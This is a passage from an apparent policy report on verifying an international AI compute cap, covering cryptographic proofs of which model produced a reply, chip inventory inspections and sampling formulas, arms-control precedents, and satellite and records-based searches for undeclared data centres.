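Such proofs used to be far too slow for large models. As recently as February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) put the best methods at thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. One researcher proved single tokens from very small models, reproducing the chip's rounding exactly, and measured a slowdown of more than a millionfold.

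In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a much faster prototype. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) lists compliance with limits on the pace of AI development as a possible use. The provider publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, then attaches to each reply a proof that those weights produced it. Anthropic tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. A single H100 produced proofs for about 110 tokens a second, or 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds. According to Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026), the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

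The proofs still take about 72 times as much chip time as the replies across all runs, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). The fingerprint takes 39 minutes to prepare and is enough for about 16 million requests. The verifier needs about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor to check a proof, which is about 19 megabytes for a request of 1,024 tokens.

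An operator could not afford to prove every reply at that price, but it doesn't have to. It can commit to all its replies and prove only those that the verifier picks:

share of replies proved = share of chips set aside for proofs ÷ overhead

The computing overhead of zero-knowledge proofs is a weaker objection than it seems, because a site can prove just a small share of its replies. If the site in the running example set aside 100 chips, or 0.1%, it could prove one reply in 94,000. An operator that invented 2,000 replies a second would expect to be caught within a minute. Even if proving a reply took a million times as much computation as producing it, the site could prove one in a billion, which would expose the same operator in about six days.

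Specialists disagree about whether a proof for one token must also cover all the text before it, which could multiply the computation required ten-thousandfold in a long conversation. FlashProve's figures already include this because they are for whole requests. The amount of data each false computation can carry also matters. A billion false tokens amount to a few gigabytes of text, but if the racks also exchange the model's intermediate results, at around 30 kilobytes per token, a billion false tokens could carry 30 TB, enough to hold a whole model many times over.

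Like recomputation, FlashProve shows only that the approved model wrote the reply, not what else the chips were doing. Its software may also contain mistakes. Anthropic proved the method's main security properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, but does not promise that the program people run matches those proofs exactly.

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) describe a faster method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. It checks only parts of a computation, which leaves some uncertainty. They tested it on Llama-2-7B, which has about a sixtieth of Maverick's parameters.

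### Inference only, or training within limits

Most of these measures are suited to proving that a site runs approved models and does nothing else. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes this from training verification, which would check that training stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP. Researchers disagree about how to divide their effort between the two.

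The verification plan that accompanies the AI 2040 scenario would start with inference and add verified training later. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* also lists inference-only use of chips first among its examples of what an operator might prove. Inference is technically easier to verify because an approved model is fixed, so the verifier only has to check that the operator used it unchanged. A small computer can repeat each reply separately, and the racks need no fast links. Training changes the model at every step and ties thousands of chips together. To record it, the verifier would have to put a tap around the whole cluster or tap the very fast links inside it. Someone would also have to judge whether that kind of training was permitted.

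Working inference checks would also make a treaty to pause training much easier for governments to accept. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) expects that if governments agreed to a pause today, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. With working inference checks, the data centres could reopen for customers.

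Lui warns against staking most of the technical and political effort on inference-only checks, but doesn't dispute that they are useful or propose rushing into training verification instead. Inference-only checks could support a pause on all training. Training verification is arguably harder, but it could allow some training to continue.

This difference is serious for a compute cap because a verifier that can only recognise approved inference can't tell a permitted run of 10²³ FLOP from one that breaks the ban at 10²⁴. It would have to prohibit both or let both pass. If governments had only inference checks, they might end up choosing between a complete pause and an unverified cap, though they wanted neither.

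Dividing the site would solve part of the problem. Suppose 90% of the racks are limited to inference and the other 10% are free for development. The verifier then knows that training takes up no more than 10% of the chips, without having to classify any training jobs. This would suit a cap on the share of computing time, except that developers also use inference to produce training data and to run AI agents that do research. It would not enforce the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, because the 10,000 free chips could reach that in three days. If the free area held only 100 chips, they would need 290 days, and the verifier could inspect the area closely. However, it would be hard for a company to do much research there.

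Inference-only checks could also miss reinforcement learning that is split between two sites. A declared site could produce the answers while a small undeclared one used them to update the model. To keep training this way, the operator would have to keep loading the new weights at the declared site, which the approved list forbids. Enforcing the list depends on controlling incoming data, and Cankaya and colleagues do not limit hidden messages sent into the site. Such control is harder at a site whose customers send it video, because it needs a fast incoming link.

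For training, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang observe that existing rules depend on developers' own reports because no technical method of verifying training exists. They propose to develop zero-knowledge proofs with an overhead of less than 10%, an ambitious target next to FlashProve's overhead of 70 to 95 times for inference. Until such a method works, the verifier of a training cap would have to rely on methods such as Shavit's snapshots of the weights, which need suitable chips, or on auditing finished models.

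### What people have built so far

Proving which model wrote a reply is the most advanced part. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers met at a workshop held by the research organisations FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety. The workshop summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), treats proving which model version is running as solvable now, and FlashProve followed within six months. Rinberg and colleagues report that Anthropic has also limited how fast data can leave its systems, although the purpose is to prevent theft of its model weights.

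Some groundwork for cooperation between distrustful parties also exists. Lawfare describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic showed how all sides could inspect the code that carries out a check. Those three were willing partners, which made the exercise much easier than one between the United States and China would be.

The tap is further behind. Cankaya and colleagues simulated part of their device in software, and the simulation handled about 39 million bits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion, about 2,500 times as much. Other engineers have built equipment that cleans traffic at that speed, and stock exchanges already use taps to record trades, so the gap looks like an engineering problem. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by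 a small team. They also assume that data cannot leave the building another way, such as by radio or through the power lines, and rely on physical security to ensure this.

No one has yet run the whole sequence, from tap to comparison, on a large commercial cluster whose operator was trying to cheat. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and finds that fifteen could build on commercial technology already in use. It rates none of the twenty as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself.

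## Facility inspections

Most of the measures described so far work only if someone goes into the building. The chip ledger needs a person to confirm the opening stock and to see that scrapped chips really are scrap. A power meter or network tap is useful only if it sits on the right cable and no other cable bypasses it. Visits could begin almost immediately with current technology, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the paper by Scher and Thiergart. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published both.)

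Inspectors are better at establishing where chips are than what the chips compute. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort.

### Four kinds of inspection

| Kind | When inspectors come | What they mainly want to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Once, soon after the operator declares its site | Whether the declaration is complete and correct |
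| Routine | Repeatedly, on agreed or random dates | Whether the registered chips are still there |
| Permanent presence | They stay at the site | What enters, leaves or changes between counts |
| Challenge | At short notice, after another party raises a suspicion | Whether a particular place holds chips or work that nobody declared |

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives each party 120 days to submit a register with the location, type, serial number and connections of its chips. A baseline inspection has to check this register in both directions. Inspectors first pick chips from the register and look for them in the building, which can reveal missing chips. They then pick racks in the building and look up their contents in the register, which can reveal chips the operator left out. If they made only the first check, an operator could keep 1,000 unregistered chips in the same hall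 and pass.

After that, the draft requires an updated register every 90 days and 14 days' notice of any planned transfer. Inspectors may watch the transfer. A broken chip counts as a working one until the verifier certifies that it has been destroyed.

Ninety days is long enough for the 29-day run in the running example to start and finish between two updates. Monthly visits on fixed dates have a similar weakness, because the operator knows when the chips have to be back. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, therefore recommends that inspections often come at short notice and at random times. Suppose each visit has a 95% chance of revealing that the 1,000 chips are gone. If visits come at random, once every 30 days on average, the chance of discovering the diversion while the run is in progress is

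1 − e^(−0.95 × 29/30) ≈ 60%

With weekly visits it rises to 98%.

Inspectors who live near a site and work there every day leave no gaps between visits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. Scher and colleagues want continuous verification at every declared site. They would also require inspectors from both the United States and China to check the code on site and approve it in writing before any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP starts. Because either side can refuse, each government could delay its rival's permitted research.

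### One visit to the example site

Suppose the verifier announces a routine visit the next morning to the site with 100,000 chips, without revealing which chips it will check. Most of the procedure that follows comes from *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), where it was designed for American export controls. Before the visit, the operator sends an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, delivery records, and the names and credentials of the staff who will accompany the inspectors.

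At the entrance, the inspectors check those staff against the list. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China. In the alleged scheme, non-working replicas with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers replaced the missing servers for inspectors to find. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

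Once inside, the inspectors draw 299 serial numbers at random from the registry and use the map to find each chip. They compare its label with the registry, look for signs that someone has changed the label, and confirm that the machine works. A forger can copy a label, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest a slower but stronger test in which the powered-on chip proves its identity with its secret key. The inspectors then pick some racks at random and check their contents against the registry.

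Inspectors next examine the seals. Each seal has a unique number and shows visible damage if someone opens the door it closes. Seals and cameras let nuclear inspectors recount the stock less often, as Nuclear Engineering International explains, and an intact seal on a rack would do the same for chips. But data centres need frequent repairs. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, the example site would replace 450 a year, or more than one a day, and each repair would break a seal. Cameras have to monitor the rack until an inspector fits a new seal. Avellar and Grunewald would place every camera in view of another, which would record anyone tampering with it.

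The inspectors also trace the cables to check that the power meter sits between the batteries and the chips, that every data line out of the hall passes through a network tap, and that nobody has reconnected fast links that the agreement forbids. This could expose forbidden training even when every chip is in its place. For example, an operator would have to explain why 1,000 chips share fast cables in a hall that it declared as separate inference racks.

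Before leaving, the inspectors ask the operator about any chips they couldn't find. If 1,000 chips are missing, a sample of 299 will include about three of them on average. If the inspectors find only one missing, the true number could be anywhere from fewer than 10 to more than 1,800 (a 95% confidence interval), so one unexplained absence should lead to a larger count. The absence may still have an innocent explanation. For example, if 20 chips were away for repair without the right paperwork, the sample would have a 6% chance of including at least one.

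The inspection report lists the serial numbers checked, the discrepancies, the operator's explanations and any follow-up the inspectors recommend. Photographs marked with the time and place go into the site's file. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors of a monitored training run may not take any data or storage devices out of the building.

### How many chips to check

The figure of 299 comes from a formula for sampling stocks of nuclear material:

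n ≈ N × (1 − β^(1/d))

Here n is the number of checks, N the number of chips in the registry, d the number missing, and β the accepted chance of missing the theft. The sample leaves out any particular missing chip with probability 1 − n/N. Inspectors overlook the diversion only if the sample leaves out all d of them, which has a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula. For the running example, with β at 5%:

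- if 1,000 chips are missing, n ≈ 100,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/1,000)) ≈ 299
- if 100 are missing, n ≈ 100,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/100)) ≈ 2,950
- if 10 are missing, n ≈ 25,900, or more than a quarter of the site.

Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann begin with this kind of sampling in *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination* and describe their methods as consistent with the IAEA's. The formula is a very close approximation. Krieger and Burr found in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing* that an exact calculation requires the same number of checks or up to three fewer. In *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020), the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), which inspects American meat, uses the simpler method that was applied above to recorded answers. The method also gives 299 checks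 when 1% of items are faulty.

Inspecting more often need not mean checking more chips over a year. The ledger had to reveal about 960 missing chips if balanced monthly, or 80 if balanced yearly. Detecting that 960 are missing takes 312 checks a month, and detecting that 80 are missing takes 3,675 checks once a year. Both schedules require about 3,700 checks a year, but monthly visits let inspectors discover a large diversion much sooner.

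The calculation assumes that the inspectors choose the chips themselves, that they draw each chip separately, and that the operator can't fill gaps or move labels ahead of them. An H100 server usually holds eight chips, so an inspector might save effort by checking every chip in 37 servers and recording 296 checks. If the operator has removed whole servers, those checks have only a 31% chance of revealing it, because each missing server accounts for eight missing chips. The inspectors have to visit nearly 300 different servers.

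Another assumption is that inspectors always recognise a false chip. *An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality*, a paper on training nuclear inspectors, distinguishes the probability of selecting a falsified item from the probability of identifying it. Inspectors would need about 600 checks if they recognised only half of the replicas they examined, and no number of checks would be enough if they read only labels and the forgeries were perfect.

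The formula also treats all items as equal. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* considers containers that hold different amounts of nuclear material, where a thief would empty the fullest ones to tamper with as few as possible. Chips pose the same problem. Suppose the site had 50,000 H100s and 20,000 newer chips, each worth 2.5 H100s. A cheat could get 1,000 H100-equivalents by taking 400 of the newer chips. Inspectors sampling from all 70,000 chips together would then need to check 522. If they instead drew 150 from each type, 300 checks would be enough, whichever mix the cheat took.

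Lu and colleagues combine many quick checks with fewer, more sensitive ones. This works because someone who takes only a little from each item has to alter many items. An operator that secretly used a tenth of each chip's time would have to tamper with 10,000 chips to gain the output of 1,000. A random sample of 30 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, though inspectors would have to examine the sample thoroughly enough to detect the tampering.

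### What arms control offers as a model

The IAEA has the longest experience of routine inspections. Scher and colleagues report that it monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities and uses over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Its early inspections focused on declared facilities. Avellar and Grunewald give this as one reason it failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme around 1990. The Model Additional Protocol of 1997 gave inspectors wider access to look for undeclared material. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site.

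Chip inspectors can use the same ledgers, seals, cameras and short-notice visits as the IAEA, but they can't rely on the same kind of physical evidence. Uranium and plutonium are radioactive and leave particles that inspectors can collect, while a chip that has left the building leaves no trace of what it computed. IAEA inspectors also mostly need to know where the material is, but someone can break a compute cap without moving a chip from its rack. The United States and China, the two countries a compute cap would most need to cover, are recognised nuclear powers and so don't have to put all their nuclear facilities under IAEA inspection.

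The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member request a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country, and may take up to 108 hours after they arrive to let them into the site. Only a three-quarters majority of the convention's Executive Council can stop the inspection. In the convention's first 25 years, no member requested one. A government that accuses another and finds nothing risks embarrassment, and it may have to reveal why it was suspicious. The possibility of an inspection can still deter cheating, but with no requests in those 25 years, there is no evidence from that period that challenge inspections would work.

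Scher and colleagues adapted this mechanism to work faster. The host must open the site within 24 hours, and until then officials may watch it and search people and vehicles that leave. In the running example, the 1,000 chips would fill 125 servers. The host could stop the run and erase the memory within a day, but getting the servers past a guarded gate would be much harder.

Their version is weaker in another respect, because an inspection needs the consensus of its Executive Council, which at first has only two members, the United States and China. If either suspected the other, the accused government could veto an inspection. Both sides must also approve the inspectors, and each country has to accept at most 20 such inspections a year. A rule closer to the Chemical Weapons Convention's, which lets an inspection go ahead unless a large majority objects, would need a council with more members.

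New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Inspectors confirmed how many warheads a missile carried or how many weapons a bomber held, as Wasil and colleagues describe. This is the closest political precedent, because two rivals inspected each other on equal terms and counted items that both had declared. But inspecting a few bases and several hundred missiles is a much smaller job than inspecting millions of chips. If 18 visits a year had to cover 60 large data centres, each would be inspected about once every three years. Inspections also last only as long as both governments want them. New START's inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

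The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range. For 13 years it let each side station inspectors at the gates of a factory that had made such missiles or similar ones. They could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, but they could not enter the factory. Inspectors stationed permanently at a data centre's gate could check deliveries of whole racks in the same way. They would detect single chips less reliably, since 1,000 would fit in a van, and they could not tell whether chips that stayed inside had been used to train a forbidden model.

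### Managed access

Inspectors with full access to a data centre may learn things unrelated to the cap, such as a company's methods or a government's military work. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security trade-off, in which the openness that proves compliance may make a state less secure. Managed access reduces the conflict by letting inspectors check a particular claim while the host keeps the rest hidden.

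Arms-control treaties offer several techniques for protecting sensitive information during inspections. Under New START, the host could cover its warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the host cover sensitive equipment, log off computers, and limit inspectors to a certain number of rooms, which they choose at random. A host that restricts access must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in another way.

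To count chips, inspectors need serial numbers, cable routes and meter readings, but they don't need to see screens, model weights or customers' names. The operator could cover the racks so that only the labels are visible, and the inspectors could use a reader that shows only whether a chip's signature matches the registry.

Two of the chemical inspection techniques are less suitable for data centres. Logging off the computers in a chemical plant protects secrets without touching the evidence, but an operator that shuts down the computers in a data centre can erase the evidence of what they were doing. Choosing rooms at random also works poorly if everything suspicious is in one room. Inspectors who may open 10 rooms out of 100 have a 10% chance of finding the one that holds the 1,000 chips.

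Military and intelligence sites are the hardest to inspect. Scher and colleagues would allow more automatic monitoring there and less physical access for foreign inspectors. They admit that unequal rules could weaken the agreement if parties consider them unfair. These sites would also be the obvious places for a government to hide a violation, because their inspections would be the lightest. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI hardware away from sensitive sites where possible, which would reduce the number of exceptions.

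### Switching off what nobody can verify

Under Article VII of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, AI hardware "must be powered off" if the agreement's technical body finds that current methods can't give sufficient assurance about what the hardware is doing. Inspectors, or another approved method, must then continually confirm that it stays off.

This rule puts the burden of uncertainty on the operator. Otherwise, an operator could keep running its chips while experts argued about whether the work was permitted. The rule also replaces the question of what chips are doing with the easier one of whether they are running. A site meter can't reveal whether 1,000 of 100,000 busy chips are doing forbidden work. But in a hall that should be shut down, 1,000 running chips would add 1 MW to a reading near zero, and even 16 would add about 16 kW.

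The rule is expensive for the operator, however. At the 2025 prices in the running example, switching off the whole site would idle about $3.1 billion worth of chips. That gives operators a reason to help develop better verification, but also to press the technical body to accept weak evidence. The draft doesn't define sufficient assurance. If the term meant a 95% chance of detecting a diversion of 1,000 chips, inspectors could meet that standard for missing chips with 299 good checks. Nobody has yet shown that any combination of measures meets it for forbidden training on chips still in their racks at a large commercial site. Scher and colleagues accept this, and expect chips to need either continuous on-site monitoring or a shutdown until the technology matures.

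The United States and China could each veto the technical body's decisions, so either could block an order to switch off its own data centres. Operators in those two countries would then be bound by the rule only if their government wanted them to be.

### Inspecting chip factories

Inspectors at a chip factory want to know how many chips it made and whether all of them were recorded in the registry. Wasil and colleagues suggest starting with an upper limit on production, which inspectors could estimate from the plant's size or its number of circuit-printing machines. They could also take samples during production to check for any security features the agreement requires.

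Inspectors would need to monitor relatively few plants. Most AI chips are made with versions of a single TSMC process, and according to Scher and colleagues, probably only two or three plants support it. Inspectors could distinguish AI chips from the phone chips made in the same plants because AI chips have much more high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. If a plant closes or switches to other products, inspectors would oversee the change, because its machines might otherwise end up in a factory that nobody monitors.

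Counting chips at the end of the packaging line would be more useful than watching the factory gate, because chips are so small. It would also protect more secrets, since inspectors would see finished chips but not how they are printed. New factories could include a counting point from the start. The IAEA encourages nuclear plant designers to plan for inspections early, a voluntary practice it calls "safeguards by design".

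TSMC is based in Taiwan, which could not easily join a treaty led by the United States and China. Taiwan isn't a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for chips. China would also have to admit inspectors to the factories that make Huawei's chips.

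### How many inspectors

The July 2026 list of very large data centres implies a world total of about 44 million H100-equivalents. To have a 95% chance of detecting that 1,000 are missing from any party's stock, inspectors have to check about 0.3% of that stock, so a worldwide round would take some 133,000 checks. If a pair of inspectors needed five minutes per check, which is a guess, monthly chip counts would occupy roughly 170 people full time, before travel and reports. Checks that required opening the server would take much longer. Still, 170 is of the same order as the 280 inspectors that Shavit reported for the IAEA.

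Stationing inspectors permanently takes more people than periodic visits and covers fewer sites. Posting two resident inspectors at each of the 60 largest data centres would take 120 people. Keeping two on duty day and night would take about ten per site, or 600 in all. Those 60 sites hold only about 27% of the world's AI computing power. Under the INF Treaty, each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at a single factory.

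The two governments could save some work by sharing equipment and visits while each draws its own conclusions. The IAEA has done this with Euratom, the European nuclear authority, since 1992. Avellar and Grunewald consider visits too costly for routine use in export control and suggest video inspections in which an auditor tells staff where to point the camera. Unpredictable instructions make it harder for the operator to prepare a false recording, but AI can now generate fake video in real time.

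They also propose asking the owner to send randomly chosen chips to an embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours. They expect this to add little to the number of chips that data centres already replace. That is true of occasional requests, but sending 299 chips a month from the example site would be about eight times its normal replacements. Meeting the deadline would show that a chip was probably in the right country, which matters for export controls, but not that it had been in its rack.

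## Finding undeclared data centres

If the 1,000 chips in the running example came from undeclared stock, they are in no registry, and the verifier has no meter or network tap in the building that houses them. Before inspectors can visit, the verifier has to find the building by its appearance or through records left from when it was built and equipped. Satellite images are especially useful between rivals, because a government can take them without the other's permission. Wasil and colleagues use the arms-control term "national technical means" for methods that need little or no access to the suspected country.

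### What a data centre looks like from above

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a 10 MW site has to get rid of about 10 MW of heat, usually with outdoor equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators beside the building, and a substation nearby. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that the main halls usually have flat, pale roofs. A large hall with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

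An analyst needs images in which each pixel is 50 cm across or less to recognise these features. The small fans on air-cooled chillers (large refrigeration units) are usually visible only when pixels are smaller than 30 cm. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so photographing all of China once would cost at least $140 million. Private groups therefore have to be selective. Epoch AI, for example, uses free, coarser images to spot newly cleared land and buys detailed images of particular places.

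The signs of a data centre vary by country and design. In China, substations often sit inside buildings. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as operators pack chips more densely.

Once analysts have found a site, they can estimate its size from the cooling equipment:

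power of the computers = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, and its model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document implied nearly the same figure. Epoch AI estimates that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. They can be far off if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. The model first gave an unrealistic 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because of such a mistake.

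Satellite images can help a verifier find undeclared data centres, because an image only has to show that a building deserves an inspection. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that such images are of limited use for tracking computing power, because they reveal little about the number or type of chips inside a building. That is a serious limitation when the verifier wants to check a declared total.

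### How small a site can be

Smaller sites have more ordinary-looking cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out what equipment a site of each size would normally have and how many other buildings have the same equipment.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Usual cooling | How it compares with other buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Rows of tall cooling towers, or a large water-cooled chiller plant | Very unusual for a building of about 2,000 m² |
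| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or beside the building | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices have the same units |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small units with outdoor condensers | The site fits in a 12-metre container, and 43% of American commercial buildings have similar units |

Cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 m² have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. A row of them beside a 2,000 m² building is therefore a good reason to look more closely. A 1 MW site lacks that clue, and a 0.1 MW site has no visible clues on the outside at all. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody hides them, but that detection becomes much harder at 1,000 and fails at 100.

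The figure of 10,000 is based on a single open study. In 2025 Joshua Clymer built a classifier that recognises data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Four sites are too few to establish a detection limit, and none was between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten say the study proves that detection is possible at 10 MW, but not that it is impossible below that, and that intelligence agencies may do better than open research.

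They do not report how often the classifier mistook another building for a data centre, which matters just as much in a search. If it wrongly flagged one building in 1,000, running it on a million buildings would produce 1,000 false leads.

People who search for data centres in practice set a higher minimum size. The Federation of American Scientists concentrated on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may be in existing buildings or city centres and lack the usual signs. Epoch AI warns that it may miss obscure sites, and that many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing power. The thresholds differ partly because recognising a data centre in an image of the right place is easier than deciding where to look.

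Other sensors help mainly once a site is under suspicion. Drones and aircraft can take closer pictures, and Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell whether a site is running. But a government can close its airspace. Instruments that detect vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions might reveal an underground site, but only from nearby. Intercepting internet traffic is less promising because the distinctive traffic of a training run stays inside the building.

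All these limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If an operator does try, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be hard to conceal. A site of 100,000 would be as large as the declared site in the running example. They stress that the range is very uncertain because researchers have hardly studied concealment.

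### How much of the world Epoch AI has mapped

Epoch AI, a non-profit group working mostly from public sources, tripled the coverage of its data centre catalogue in about a year. In November 2025, the catalogue covered an estimated 15% of the AI computing power that manufacturers had delivered, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By September 2026 it covered 44%, at 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The estimate for 3 December 2026 is 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

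The other 54% is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI gives priority to large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. In late November it listed 96 sites with a combined 15.1 GW of computing equipment, an average of almost 160 MW each. Even a complete catalogue of large sites would not include a 1 MW building.

Epoch AI's leads come largely from people who are not hiding anything. It starts with news reports, company announcements, social media and existing databases. After a newspaper mentioned a county in Mississippi, it found some Amazon data centres there by searching for cleared land and comparing the buildings with those at an Amazon site in Indiana. It came across data centres belonging to Amazon and Microsoft while studying a Meta site in Ohio. A secret site might be found by chance like this, but its owner would take care not to announce it.

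Coverage is thinnest in China, one of the two countries that a cap would most need to include. Globaia's *The Build-out* notes that only three of the 86 sites in the September catalogue were Chinese, which reflects what open sources can verify rather than where companies are building. Analysts can still learn a good deal about a Chinese site once they know where it is. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, the cooling model and company disclosures to estimate that a site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of computing equipment. That is about 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent, compared with 0.84 kW from Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2, the largest American site. A hidden site with Huawei's chips would therefore give off about two and a half times as much heat as Colossus 2 for the same computing power.

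### Permits, purchases and customs records

Building a data centre produces paperwork. In the United States, the backup generators normally need an air-quality permit because they burn diesel, and the permit gives their number and capacity. Applications often include the address, the owner and even blueprints. Elsewhere the rules differ, and a government that wanted to hide a site could keep its permits secret. Published documents can also be wrong. The Federation of American Scientists compared satellite images of two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, with company announcements and found inconsistencies at both.

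The chips leave a separate trail of contracts, shipments and payments. Smuggling into China is a realistic test of how much of that trail investigators can recover, because smugglers try to hide it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of the country's total. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, less than half of the median. Even for those, a court document that proves a chip was smuggled may not show which building it ended up in.

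Records can still reveal very small shipments. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. At the price used in the running example, the average shipment held eight or nine chips, about one server. But all 50 shipments together held only about 430 chips, less than 0.1% of Epoch AI's median estimate.

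The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. Server listings that stated a quantity had an average stock of around 1,200 chips, slightly more than the total diverted in the running example. An advertisement doesn't prove that the seller has the chips, but it gives investigators a seller to ask about.

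Ownership is often harder to establish than the purchase itself. Megaspeed, reportedly the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, imported $4.6 billion worth between 2022 and 2025. C4ADS describes it as having a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. If investigators are unsure who is behind so large a buyer, a company that bought 1,000 chips might attract no attention.

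One way to find undeclared data centres is to combine records that are each weak evidence alone. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a short proposal that its author calls very raw, would adapt anti-money-laundering systems to AI by linking data on company ownership, hardware purchases, customs, building permits, electricity use and job advertisements. If a new company with no obvious customers buys servers, leases a warehouse and asks for a larger grid connection within a few months, it is much more suspicious than a company that does only one of these things.

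### The limit set by production

The number of chips produced limits how many could be hidden in undeclared data centres. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million chips and could not identify the owners of 4.5 million of them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace all but about a million of these, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

The production figure is too high to be a useful limit on the size of a single hidden cluster. A million H100-equivalents in one place would draw around 1,000 MW, about as much as the largest AI data centres in the world, and would be extremely hard to hide from satellites. The figure is more useful as a limit on the total computing power across all hidden sites. A million missing chips could supply 100 sites of 10,000 chips each, or 1,000 sites of the size in the running example.

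The limit also depends on chips staying with their recorded owners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* says that its estimates for China exclude smuggled chips, so some chips attributed to owners elsewhere may be in China. A government could also take 50,000 chips from a domestic company and order it to keep quiet, and the public count would still show them as traced. Only an opening declaration that inspectors had checked would reveal the discrepancy.

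Chip production has also grown. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom alone shipped about 800,000 AI chips for Google in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. Unless the verifier tracks new chips from the factory, a few months of output could make the old limit meaningless.

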